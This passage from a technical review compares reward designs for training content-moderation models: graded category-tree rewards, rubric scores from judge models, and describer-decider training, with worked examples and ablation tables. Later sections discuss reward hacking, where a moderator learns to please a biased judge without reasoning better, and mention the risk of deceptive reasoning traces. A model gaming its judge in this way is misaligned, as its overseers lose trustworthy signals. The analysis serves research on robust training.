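| 2.00, 2.00, 2.00, −0.25 (underage smoking) | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
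| 2.00, 2.00, 2.00, 1.00 (correct path, broken tags) | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 2.00, 0.75, 0.75, −0.25 | +1.49, −0.08, −0.08, −1.33 |
| 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.00 (unparseable), −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

*GDEPO* (2026) proves that when developers add several rewards together, a correct answer can get a negative advantage. In the third row, for example, a correct path with a broken tag gets the same negative advantage as a wrong path.

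The grading matters in the fourth row, where the mean is 0.8125 and the standard deviation is about 0.798. A label-match reward would have given the three wrong answers −0.58 each. Hi-Guard's reward puts almost all of the penalty on the near miss and very little on the two gross errors.

The usual order would cause a different problem in the same group. Edge-counting scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0.75 give advantages of +1.26, −0.98, −0.98 and +0.70, so training would make the wrong answer, underage smoking, more likely even though the group contains the right one. This supports Li and colleagues' design better than the argument about confusable siblings does.

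The fifth row counts against it, because training reinforces the answer "cat abuse" when no answer is correct and three are near misses. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, describe this as a general flaw of GRPO with graded rewards: a wrong answer gets a positive advantage whenever it scores above the average of a poor group. Under the usual order, the answer reinforced in such a group would at least be the one closest to the truth. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), on language-model agents, found that when every attempt in a group fails, small differences in a secondary reward are likewise stretched into full-sized advantages. Lowering that reward's weight didn't help.

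Larger groups are more likely to contain both near misses and gross errors. Suppose, for illustration, that each answer is independently correct with probability 0.80, a near miss with probability 0.12 and a gross error with probability 0.08. A group of four then contains both kinds of mistake about 9 per cent of the time, and a group of sixteen about 64 per cent. Li and colleagues used groups of four, so much of their grading may have cancelled out.

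On safe posts, the graded reward gives exactly the same advantages as a label-match reward, as long as the format is right. Every category path is wrong and scores −0.25, while "No Risk" scores 2.00.

### Ways to keep the grading

Not dividing by the standard deviation would preserve the gap. With three correct answers, cat abuse would get −0.94 and underage smoking −1.69. But the division also affects how much weight training gives to easy and hard posts. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), it multiplies the value of a small improvement by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the current success rate. This factor is 2 when p is 50 per cent and 3.3 when p is 90 per cent. In an experiment on tool use, Liu, Dong and colleagues found that a model trained without the division learned to make correct calls as well as one trained with it, but failed to learn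 the required format.

Their own method normalises each reward separately before adding them. It wouldn't restore the difference between cat abuse and underage smoking, because in a group with three correct answers the accuracy reward still has only two values.

Garg and colleagues instead raise the baseline. They subtract the group's mean or a fixed threshold for correctness, whichever is higher, so a wrong answer can never get a positive advantage. With a threshold of 1.00, the fifth row of the table would become −0.25, −1.25, −1.25 and −1.25 before any rescaling. Models trained this way on coding did better on mathematics than GRPO-trained ones, and those trained on mathematics did better on coding. Garg and colleagues did not test moderation, and the near misses would still get the more negative advantages.

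### Evidence from patents

The closest comparison between a graded reward and a plain one comes from patent classification, which also uses a category tree. *Reasoning for Hierarchical Text Classification* (Jiang, Sun and Goetz, 2025) trained language models with GRPO to place patents in one of 8 sections, then one of 117 classes, then one of 500 subclasses. One version of the reward gave credit for each correct level, weighted by the logarithm of the number of categories at that level. An answer with the right section and class but the wrong subclass would earn about 0.52 out of 1. The other version gave credit only for the correct subclass.

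| Model | Test patents | Subclass accuracy, credit per level | Subclass accuracy, subclass only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | US | 59.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | European | 50.1% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | US | 59.0% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | European | 48.4% | 48.7% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the plain reward is sufficient. Their graded reward had no penalties, so the patent result doesn't test Hi-Guard's reversed order, but it is a reason to expect less from any grading by tree. *TaxonRL* (2026) also uses a graded reward without penalties, adding credit for correct intermediate attributes when a model compares species in photographs.

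### What each ingredient contributed

Li and colleagues then added the category paths and the graded reward to the ablation that had shown the value of written definitions. They ran it with the 7B model alone and with the 2B filter in front, on categories seen and unseen in training. Precision and recall are averages over the risky categories.

| Version | Seen: accuracy | Seen: precision / recall | Unseen: accuracy | Unseen: precision / recall |
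|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B alone, label match | 72.82 | 43.38 / 72.45 | 62.68 | 34.57 / 52.78 |
| + rules in the prompt | 75.84 | 47.84 / 77.95 | 73.81 | 38.40 / 53.71 |
| + category paths | 79.23 | 53.67 / 76.60 | 80.59 | 49.70 / 51.86 |
| + graded reward | 81.22 | 52.47 / 79.35 | 80.66 | 48.68 / 57.79 |
| With filter, label match | 83.28 | 52.63 / 73.44 | 79.16 | 42.49 / 54.23 |
| + rules in the prompt | 84.33 | 55.90 / 78.68 | 81.56 | 44.06 / 54.65 |
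| + category paths | 85.57 | 60.50 / 77.75 | 83.80 | 53.11 / 53.12 |
| + graded reward (Hi-Guard) | 86.52 | 59.30 / 80.47 | 84.11 | 52.72 / 59.42 |

On unseen categories, the 7B model's accuracy rose by about 18 points. The written rules added 11.13 points, the category paths 6.78 and the graded reward 0.07. On seen categories, the graded reward added more, 1.99 of the 8.40 points gained. Putting the filter in front of the plainest version raised accuracy by more than the three changes combined on seen categories, and by nearly as much on unseen ones.

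Part of the gain from category paths may come from the extra policy text. The version without paths included definitions only for the most specific categories, while the version with paths also included definitions for the three levels above them.

Accuracy is a poor guide when most posts are safe. If one test post in five is risky, as in the stream that Hi-Guard handles, a program that always answered "No Risk" would score 80 per cent, higher than the first two versions of the 7B model on either set. Recall shows a clearer effect of the graded reward. It rose in all four comparisons, by about 2.7 points on seen categories and 6 on unseen ones, while precision fell by between 0.4 and 1.2 points. If one post in five is risky and the categories are of similar size, a six-point rise in recall should by itself add over a point of accuracy. The 7B model gained only 0.07 points, so on those assumptions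 it made almost as many new mistakes on safe posts as it corrected on risky ones.

The sibling penalties may not have caused the higher recall. On a risky post, a label-match reward gives "No Risk" the same score as a wrong path. The graded reward gives a path that goes wrong at levels 1 to 3 between 0.75 and 1.00 more than "No Risk", which pushes an unsure moderator towards naming some risk. Li and colleagues introduced the penalty for confusing safe and risky content together with the sibling penalties, so their ablation can't separate their effects. A run with the sibling penalties in the usual order would test the disputed part of the design directly.

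The graded reward also cut the GPU time for inference on the two test sets, by 25 per cent for the 7B model alone and by 33 per cent with the filter. The prompt stayed the same, so the most likely reason is that the model wrote shorter answers, although the reward has no term for length.

### Ten days in use

Li and colleagues then ran Hi-Guard on 10 per cent of Xiaohongshu's live content for ten days. Accuracy was 85.06 per cent, average precision on risky content 51.09 per cent and recall 79.14 per cent. Accuracy and recall were close to the results on seen categories, but precision was eight points lower. About half of the posts that Hi-Guard put in a risk category didn't belong there, though some may have broken a different rule.

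The share of content sent to human moderators fell by 56.38 per cent, to 0.24 per cent, which implies it was about 0.55 per cent before. That is a large reduction for a platform of this size. The figure compares the whole system with the one it replaced, and the ablation suggests that the filter and the written rules contributed more to the reduction than the reward did.

### What a tree cannot express

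A category path records which rule a post breaks, but not the exceptions to that rule. The correct answer for the health ministry's poster is "No Risk", and a moderator that answers Underage Drinking receives −0.25, the same reward it would receive for giving that answer to a photograph unrelated to alcohol. A platform could add a category for exempt depictions, but this would make the tree much larger. *SingGuard* (2026), a safety filter from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, instead keeps exceptions in the text of the rules. Its training data includes cases where adding an exemption to a rule changes the correct label for the same content from unsafe to safe.

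Posts that break several rules are a more serious problem for Hi-Guard's reward. Suppose a video shows a fifteen-year-old drinking and smoking, and its recorded label is Underage Drinking. A moderator that answers "Underage Smoking" has identified a real violation but receives the heaviest penalty in the tree. Sibling categories, such as these two, are probably the most likely to occur together, since a party with underage drinking may well have underage smoking too. One of Li and colleagues' examples, a studio portrait labelled as underwear exposure, also shows a bottle of alcohol next to the child.

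Other projects allow more than one violation per item. *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark with 5,155 items, labels each item with all the violations it contains. *LPG* (2026), a text filter that takes a numbered policy as input, outputs every rule the content breaks. A reward for such output would have to compare the predicted violations with the correct ones, adding credit for each violation found and subtracting some for each false one.

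Sometimes a post doesn't contain enough evidence for a decision. If the woman of 25 who looks much younger posts her picture without giving her age, a careful human moderator might want to see her profile first. Hi-Guard still has to choose between a path in the tree and "No Risk". *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) has a separate test for whether a model recognises that the evidence is insufficient, and also tests whether it recognises which rules apply to a post and how they interact.

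Severity doesn't follow from position in the tree either, since neighbouring categories can differ greatly in the harm they do and distant ones can be equally trivial. Making high, medium and low risk the top level of the tree wouldn't solve this under Hi-Guard's formula, because mistaking a high-risk post for a low-risk one would be a level 1 error and get one of the smallest penalties. Severity fits better on a separate scale. *SafeAtlas-VL*, a family of safety filters, sorts content into five ordered levels of safety and also converts them into a continuous score.

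## A judge model that scores reasoning against the policy

With a rubric reward, developers write criteria that a good reasoning trace should meet, a judge model checks the trace against them, and its score becomes part of the reward. The judge can check whether the trace mentions the purpose of the health ministry's poster, so the reward can credit the moderator for considering the exception that covers it, which a label or category tree can't do.

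A compiler can check a program, and software can check many of the steps in a calculation, but Liu and colleagues point out that no comparable tool exists for a moderator's reasoning. A judge model is the closest available substitute, but it makes mistakes.

### From broad principles to yes-or-no questions

*Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) described how to train a harmless chatbot using feedback from a model that followed a short list of written principles, instead of human labels for harm. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues objected that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful.

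Mu and colleagues at OpenAI split their rules for a chatbot's behaviour into true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or criticises the user. A judge model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward is a weighted sum of the estimates. They fitted the weights on synthetic answers whose ranking they already knew. They had found that language models are more accurate when they judge one narrow question at a time than when they rate an answer against a whole policy.

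The judge has to be accurate, though. On a hand-labelled set of 518 answers, the smallest of four judge models judged the statements correctly 44 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The next two reached 68 and 75 per cent, and the largest reached 94 per cent.

In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, used a judge to train the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. They gave it the detailed policy rules for the relevant category, such as self-harm, and had it score the chatbot's answers for compliance. When selecting examples for supervised fine-tuning, they ran the judge several times on each answer and kept the lowest score, since a single run might overlook a problem. During reinforcement learning, they hid the reasoning trace from the judge to reduce the chance of teaching the model to write deceptive traces. Moderation projects have mostly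 scored the trace directly instead.

### The underage-drinking clause as a rubric

The clause against depictions of underage drinking, with its invented exception for public-health campaigns, could become five criteria:

1. The trace gives evidence that someone in the post is a minor.
2. It identifies the drinking, the bottle or the alcohol-related setting.
3. If the post might belong to a public-health campaign, it considers the exception.
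4. It describes the picture and the text accurately.
5. The decision follows from what the trace has established.

The condition in the third criterion is there so that the moderator doesn't have to mention public-health campaigns in every trace about a bar.

Li and colleagues print the trace that Hi-Guard generated for the bar post. It describes two girls in a bar, one of them drinking beer, and adds that drinking may count as inappropriate behaviour. It then concludes that the image contains nothing else illegal or harmful. It never mentions the girls' age or the caption, in which the post's author describes lying about hers. The table scores this trace and two invented ones about the health poster. One calls the poster a violation because a boy who looks fifteen is holding a beer bottle. The other is a two-sentence answer that the poster is exempt because it belongs to a health ministry's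 campaign.

| Criterion | Hi-Guard on the bar post (right) | Poster is a violation (wrong) | Poster is exempt (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence of age | No | Yes | No |
| 2. Alcohol identified | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. Exception considered | Yes, not relevant | No | Yes |
| 4. Accurate description | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Decision follows | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 2 or 3 | 4 | 3 |

It is unclear whether the trace for the bar post meets the fourth criterion, because Li and colleagues describe the bottle as standing on the table, while the trace describes one girl as drinking. A judge would need to see the picture to settle this.

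For the bar post, the rubric works as its designers would want. A label-match reward gives Hi-Guard's answer full marks, while the rubric score reflects how little of the clause the trace applied. For the poster, the wrong answer scores higher under the rubric because an equal-weight sum treats the exception as one item out of five, whereas in the policy it reverses the outcome. *RuleSafe-VL* calls this relation an override, in which one rule supersedes the default effect of another, and distinguishes it from gating, in which one rule must be satisfied before another applies.

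Mu and colleagues expressed such relations by classing combinations of true and false statements as "ideal", "less good" or "unacceptable", so one serious fault could make an answer unacceptable regardless of its other qualities. But they chose the combinations according to the kind of response each request called for. To do the same for moderation, we would need to know in advance whether the poster is exempt, which is what the moderator is supposed to work out.

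### How *BLM-Guard* trains and rewards its moderator

*BLM-Guard* comes mainly from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, and moderates advertisements 5 to 45 seconds long. Each advertisement has labels for severity, risk scenario (such as false marketing) and the violation type within that scenario (such as an exaggerated promise of income). The training data include advertisements that professional moderators checked and advertisements that a rule-based system flagged, with popular advertisements that drew few complaints as harmless examples.

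Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic reasoning:

1. A program samples sixteen frames from the video, compares each with seven short descriptions of risks, and keeps three frames that match well and come from different parts of the video.
2. InternVL-3-78B, a large open vision-language model, describes the frames and the transcript of the speech, looks for possible violations and their causes, and gives a verdict under the rules.
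3. The moderator, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, learns to give the correct label. A second term in the objective pulls the wording of its trace towards keywords for the correct scenario and violation type.

The keyword term trains the moderator to use the policy's vocabulary but can't train it to use those words for good reasons, because a trace that contains "false marketing" earns the reward regardless of the rest of the sentence.

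The moderator is then trained with GRPO, using a reward that adds three parts. The category match gives 1 if both the scenario and the violation type are correct, 0.5 if only the scenario is, and 0 otherwise. Unlike Hi-Guard's, this partial credit follows the usual order. The format reward gives 1 for the right tags. The third part comes from a judge model, which receives the moderator's trace, the correct labels and the moderation guidelines. The judge generates its own criteria, such as whether the causal explanation is clear and whether the trace attributes the risk correctly. It weights each criterion, scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and adds up the weighted scores. A score of 1 means that both the reasoning and the conclusion agree with the policy.

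*BLM-Guard* presents the flexible criteria as a remedy for policy drift, the gradual change of rules. A platform can edit the guidelines that the judge receives without retraining the judge. But the category match still depends on the old labels, which the judge also receives. These labels could conflict with the new guidelines until somebody corrected them.

Writing new criteria for every answer also causes a problem specific to GRPO, which compares answers within a group. Suppose two traces are equally good, each scoring 1 for clarity and 0.5 for attribution. If the judge weights these criteria 0.8 and 0.2 for the first trace but 0.4 and 0.6 for the second, the first gets 0.9 and the second gets 0.7. In a group of only these two answers, with everything else equal, their advantages would be +1 and −1. Writing the criteria once per advertisement and using them for the whole group would avoid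 this.

### What the judge added

The ablation in *BLM-Guard* adds the rewards one at a time. Strict accuracy requires both the scenario and the violation type to be correct. Precision and recall refer to harmful advertisements. Consistency measures how well the reasoning follows moderation principles, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Strict accuracy | Precision | Recall | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
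| Rule-guided fine-tuning | 0.783 | 0.882 | 0.853 | 0.776 |
| + category-match reward | 0.801 | 0.915 | 0.874 | 0.781 |
| + judge's score | 0.914 | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.845 |

The category match raised strict accuracy by less than two points, while the judge raised it by more than eleven, which removed over half of the remaining errors. *BLM-Guard* gives no confidence intervals for these figures, but chance is unlikely to explain an eleven-point gain unless the test set was very small.

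It is less clear why the judge helped so much. It may have taught the moderator to apply the guidelines. It may also have let the moderator learn from the hard advertisements that *BLM-Guard* deliberately collects. If the reward covered only category match and format, many of these advertisements would produce groups of answers with equal rewards, which the training skips. A judge that knows the correct label can still rank wrong answers by how close their reasoning comes to it. In that case, the improvement would come from using the labels to give graded rewards, and the guidelines might have contributed little. Running the judge once without the guidelines and once without the labels would separate the two explanations, but the ablation includes neither run.

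The rise in consistency is weaker evidence than the rise in accuracy because the consistency score also comes from a model, based on GPT-4o. *BLM-Guard* calls both this scorer and the judge used in training the "guide model", and both score agreement with moderation principles. If they are the same model or score traces similarly, a higher consistency score shows only that the moderation model learned to produce traces that the judge scores highly. Human moderators could have checked whether the traces improved. Li and colleagues did this for Hi-Guard, whose reward had no rubric. Five professional moderators compared traces from three versions of the model on 170 correctly classified posts and ranked the final version's best in 73.3 per cent of cases.

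In a larger comparison with eight other models, *BLM-Guard* does not lead on every metric, despite the caption's claim that it "achieves the strongest results across all metrics". Its recall on harmless advertisements is 0.781. Five of the others do better, the best with 0.931. If the figure is accurate, *BLM-Guard* flags more than a fifth of harmless advertisements. Its untrained base model has a recall of 0.755, so the training didn't make this worse.

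The figures in that table are also inconsistent with each other. Precision depends on the recall for violations, the recall for harmless advertisements, and the share of violations in the test set. *BLM-Guard*'s precision of 0.976 and recall of 0.962 fit its harmless recall of 0.781 only if about nine in ten test advertisements were violations. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, another model in the comparison, gives about one in three. One test set can't have both shares, so at least one column must measure something other than what the caption describes. The 0.781 may be wrong or mean something else, and so may the better figures beside it.

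### Meta's rubric reward

In their study of Meta's moderation tasks, Liu and colleagues added a rubric reward to the label, format and length rewards. A judge model answers questions about the whole reasoning trace, and its answers become a single score. In a profile-comparison task, for example, the judge checks whether the reasoning correctly compares the two profile images. On the first task, the rubric focused on whether the trace followed the instructions and stayed faithful to the facts in the policy.

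| Model | Rewards | Recall | Precision | F1 (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Label, format and length | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) |
| Qwen3-8B | The same plus rubric | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Label, format and length | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The same plus rubric | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The intervals overlap for both models, so the gains of twelve and six points are uncertain. The differences could still be real, and a post-by-post comparison on the same test set would be more sensitive than comparing two separate intervals. The two models also moved in the same direction, which they didn't do with the length reward.

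The rubric raised precision by 13 points in one model and 9 in the other, whereas the length reward had failed to raise it. We would expect this gain if the moderator had learned to check exceptions, but other things could have the same effect, such as a judge that penalises any accusation without quoted evidence. Liu and colleagues don't break the errors down by clause or exception, so we can't tell what caused the gain.

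People supplied the rubric labels for the third task. The rubric reward improved the area under the precision–recall curve, a summary of performance across all cut-offs, by 4 per cent over label and format rewards alone. This smaller result matters because it doesn't depend on a judge model's scores during training.

Liu and colleagues note that the judge's capacity limits the size of the groups, although larger groups helped on their first task. With five criteria and 64 answers per post, asking about each criterion separately takes 320 judgments. Asking about all five in one call reduces this to 64, but gives up the narrow questions that Mu and colleagues found more reliable.

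### A well-argued wrong decision

Liu and colleagues weighted the four rewards equally, at 0.25 each. If each reward runs from 0 to 1, the health poster is an example of how this weighting can go wrong.

| Answer to the poster | Label | Format | Length | Rubric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt, well argued | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Violation, well argued | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Exempt, badly argued at full length | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
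| Exempt, badly argued and too short | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A moderation model can therefore get a higher reward for arguing persuasively for the wrong decision than for reaching the right decision with a poor explanation. In a group of three persuasive wrong answers and one poorly explained right answer, each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and the right answer gets −1.73. A label-match reward would give the right answer +1.73.

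A developer can prevent this by giving the label more weight than length and rubric combined. Every right decision then scores higher than every wrong one, as long as the format is correct. With 0.5 for the label, 0.3 for the rubric and 0.1 each for length and format, the best wrong answer scores 0.5 and the worst right one 0.6. The developer could also count the rubric only when the decision is correct, but then the rubric couldn't distinguish between answers in a group where all the decisions are wrong.

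The case for equal weights is that labels can be wrong too. If the annotator forgot the exception and labelled the poster a violation, the "well-argued wrong decision" is the correct reading of the policy, and the rubric still rewards it when the label does not. How much weight to give the rubric depends on whether the judge or the annotators make more mistakes. A platform can estimate this by having experts relabel a sample of the posts on which the two disagree.

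A good judge should rarely give a wrong decision full marks. If it applied the third criterion properly, it would deduct points from a trace that ignored the poster's purpose. The case in the second row of the table occurs only if the judge misses the same exception as the moderator, which is plausible when both are language models with similar training.

### Whether the judge should know the label

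Giving the judge the correct label is an easy way to stop it from rewarding wrong answers that are argued persuasively. *BLM-Guard* does this. Its judge gives the top score only to answers whose conclusion agrees with the policy, so a wrong decision with good reasoning probably gets at most 0.5. With the format reward, that answer would total at most 1.5, compared with at least 2 for a fully correct decision in the right format.

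The drawback is that the judge may only check whether the answer agrees with the label instead of assessing the reasoning. For example, a trace that flags the bar post because the lighting looks seedy reaches the correct decision, so a judge given the label may be less likely to mark down the argument. Mistaken labels create another problem. If the poster were wrongly labeled "violation", a judge without the label could still give full marks to the trace that applies the exception and none to the trace that ignores it, and both answers would total 0.75 under Meta's weights. A judge that followed the label would reverse those marks, so the correct reading of the policy would total 0.50 and the incorrect one 1.00. The rubric would then act as a second label reward, raising the label's effective weight to 0.50.

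As a compromise, when Guan and colleagues had a label, they told the judge that "another AI determined" the answer and asked it to explain whether it agreed. The label could come from a person or a model and could be wrong, and this wording presents it as an opinion the judge can reject. In their experience, this guided the judge without making it depend too heavily on noisy labels.

A developer could measure the problem by showing the judge the same trace twice, once with the true label and once with the opposite one. If the judge is grading the reasoning, its scores for evidence of age or accuracy of description should hardly change. *BLM-Guard* doesn't report such a test.

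Guan and colleagues hid the reasoning trace from the judge, which still had plenty to assess in a chatbot's final answer. Hiding it isn't much use for moderation, because a moderation model's final answer may be only a category path or the word "true". The judge would then have only the decision to grade, unless the model also wrote a separate explanation for the post's author.

### How reliable judges are with pictures

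*BLM-Guard* lists the trace, the labels and the guidelines as the judge's inputs, but not the video. If the judge didn't receive the video, it couldn't check whether the trace described the advertisement truthfully. Even a judge that receives the images or video may not check the trace against them properly.

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, asked vision-language models which of two answers to a question about a picture was better. Removing the picture lowered the judges' accuracy by less than three points on one benchmark and less than five on another. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.45 to 65.46 per cent on the first. The judges mostly preferred the answer with more facts, context or detail. When that answer was the wrong one, accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower on the first benchmark than when it was right. In one example, the question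 was what a park was called, but the photograph didn't show its name. The judge chose an answer that gave a false name, although the same model, when answering the question itself, recognised that the name wasn't visible.

This suggests that in moderation, a trace with invented details about the bottle's label or the boy's school uniform could beat a shorter, accurate one. Requiring answers of equal length reduced the bias but left most of it in place. Zou and colleagues had more success when the judge first corrected the candidate answers against the picture and then compared them with the corrected version, which raised accuracy by up to 9.8 points.

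Their judges included several older models, such as GPT-4o and the open LLaVA family. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They gave fourteen models a picture, a question and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation, and asked whether the answer was correct. The judges had no reference answer. The pictures were medical images, charts and scenes that often cause models to report things that aren't there.

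| Average over 14 judges | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary explanation misled the judges as much as arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques. When a plausible explanation was added to wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect", the judge accepted more than a third of them. Open models lost about 20 points on average, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which is about the size likely to be used as a judge during training, fell from 40.6 to 12.5 per cent with reasoning traces. Two models rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without: Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2 to 6 points, depending on the kind of explanation, and GPT-5.6 Luna by 6 to 11.

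The judges themselves answered only 52 per cent of these hard questions correctly. On easier questions, which they answered correctly 93 per cent of the time, persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84 to 77 per cent. On a separate set of pictures, drawing a box around the object an answer named, as a moderator might do to point out the bottle, made the judges even more lenient.

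These results are less worrying for GRPO because it subtracts each group's mean reward, which cancels any extra credit the judge gives equally to every answer in the group. Cai and colleagues found that the judges became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, with no clear change in their average ability to tell the two apart. Uneven leniency does not cancel, so when a group contains a fluent wrong trace and a terse correct one, an explanation could still change which one scores higher.

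A lenient judge also gives less information. If a group contains one right and one wrong answer, and the judge accepts or rejects each independently at the average rates for reasoning traces, it gives both the same verdict about 66 per cent of the time. It accepts only the right answer in 25 per cent of cases and only the wrong one in 8 per cent. A finer scale than accept or reject would produce fewer ties, but Cai and colleagues found that explanations raised the scores of wrong answers on numerical scales too.

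In tests with ten of the judges, telling them to decide conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25 per cent in relative terms, and telling them to answer the question before judging increased it by 13 per cent. The effect varied between models, and the conservative instruction made one of them slightly worse.

*Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (Shih, Wu and Chen, 2026), by contrast, reports strong agreement between a judge model and human scores on text, audio, images and video. But the test had only 280 samples, and general agreement is weak evidence of agreement on the borderline cases where a moderation rubric would matter most. None of these studies used content policies, so nobody has yet measured how often a judge would miss an exception like the one for the health poster.

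### When the judge's score rises without better reasoning

Training can make a judge's errors worse, because the moderator learns from whatever the judge rewards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases (towards long or confident answers, for example) and random noise. Reward hacking occurs when the bias part grows during training.

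In Meta's runs, the reward for correct labels soon levelled off, while the rubric score kept rising for most of the training. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the moderator was learning more of the task's structure, but the curve would look the same if it were learning to write what the judge scores highly. The higher F1 on the first task partly supports their interpretation, because F1 doesn't depend on the judge. Some of the later rise in the rubric score could still come from the judge's bias.

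A second judge can help tell the difference. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes randomly leaving out some criteria during training, scores the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one from another model family. A judge that always scores too high shifts its whole curve by a constant amount, so the warning sign is a gap between the two judges' scores that widens during training. The check also counts the criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but the stronger judge rejects. For a moderation model, that count could show which clause or exception the training judge was failing to enforce.

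The stronger judge can also be wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counted a criterion as satisfied only if all three agreed. Measured against human graders in medicine and science, the individual models had macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3, about the same as the agreement between human graders.

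## Rewarding an explanation for leading to the right decision

A developer can test whether a reasoning trace is useful instead of asking a judge model whether it is good. A second model reads the trace without seeing the post and makes the moderation decision. The model that wrote the trace earns a reward if that decision is correct.

Suppose a description of the health ministry's poster mentions a boy of about fifteen and a beer bottle but leaves out the ministry and the line about liver damage. A reader with only this description and the policy will call the poster a violation, so the description earns 0. A description that includes the poster's purpose earns 1. The writer can therefore learn to report the facts that the exception depends on, without anyone writing a criterion for them. The method should also do better with the trace that flags the bar post because the lighting looks seedy,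 since a separate reader that knows the clause would find no mention of a minor or alcohol in that text.

In *CapRL*, an earlier example from image captioning, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a caption and multiple-choice questions about the picture, and used the share it answered correctly as the caption's reward. They kept only questions that a vision-language model got right with the picture and wrong without it, so that the language model could answer few of them from general knowledge alone. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video.

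### A describer and a decider

Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, applied the idea to moderation at Meta. Their task was to find misleading advertisements, whose landing page (the page that opens when a user clicks) contradicts the advertisement or fails to deliver what it promises. They split the moderator into two models, called the describer and the decider here. Each round of training has four steps:

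1. The describer receives the advertisement's text, images or video together with the landing page. It writes a summary of each, 200 to 400 words long. Its prompt tells it not to make the decision.
2. A third model writes altered summaries as extra training data. Some introduce a contradiction between the advertisement and the page, some are harmless paraphrases, and some are borderline.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the decider to label the summaries. The decider receives the policy text and the summaries, but no pictures.
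4. GRPO trains the describer. It writes 16 candidate descriptions of each advertisement, and each earns 1 if the decider's decision matches the label and 0 otherwise. A KL penalty discourages drift from the original model.

The next round begins with the refined describer and continues the decider's training.

Because the decider learns from labels in step 3, the weakness of label matching can return. If seedy lighting happens to appear alongside violations in the training set, the decider may learn to flag it, and the describer will then be rewarded for mentioning it.

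A larger model labelled about 120,000 training examples, and human annotators added a small set. During training, a "correct" decision therefore usually meant one that agreed with the larger model. The test was stricter, using about 2,000 examples whose labels domain specialists had corrected. Ahmed and colleagues weighted these examples by how common each kind of advertisement is in practice.

Their main metric is F1 on non-misleading advertisements, because a false alarm blocks a legitimate advertiser. It is also more sensitive than F1 on misleading advertisements. The published precision and recall figures imply that misleading advertisements made up about 77 per cent of the weighted test set, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 87 on misleading advertisements and 0 on non-misleading ones.

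| Version | Non-misleading: precision / recall | Non-misleading: F1 | Misleading: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model, reasoning step by step | 82.63 / 52.41 | 64.14 | 91.78 |
| Untrained describer and decider | 87.35 / 51.68 | 64.94 | 92.22 |
| Decider trained on real summaries | 75.37 / 73.07 | 74.21 | 92.52 |
| Round 1: altered summaries added | 75.93 / 73.61 | 74.75 | 92.66 |
| Round 2: describer refined once | 75.68 / 69.11 | 72.25 | 92.25 |
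| Round 3: describer refined twice | 78.00 / 80.54 | 79.25 | 93.73 |
| Round 3, no real misleading examples | 78.40 / 78.03 | 78.21 | 93.58 |
| One model, supervised fine-tuning | 76.80 / 73.94 | 75.34 | 92.88 |

Each round trains the describer last, so the new reward did not affect the round 1 score. About ten of the fifteen F1 points gained over the untrained single model came from training the decider on labels. The first refinement of the describer then lowered F1 by 2.5 points, and the second raised it by 7. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the dip to a temporary mismatch between the two models. They report one figure per round and no confidence intervals, so it is hard to say how much of this swing would recur in another training run.

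The final score is still about four points higher than that of a single model trained with supervised fine-tuning. The share of legitimate advertisements wrongly flagged fell from 26 per cent in round 1 to 19 per cent in round 3, while the share of misleading ones caught barely changed.

The cause of that gain is less clear. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the 4.5 points gained between rounds 1 and 3 to refining the describer, but elsewhere they count the same points as part of the altered summaries' contribution. The describer and the summaries both changed from round to round, and the decider also received more training. Three rounds with the describer frozen would show how much the usefulness reward contributed, but Ahmed and colleagues don't report such a run.

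### How firmly an explanation settles the answer

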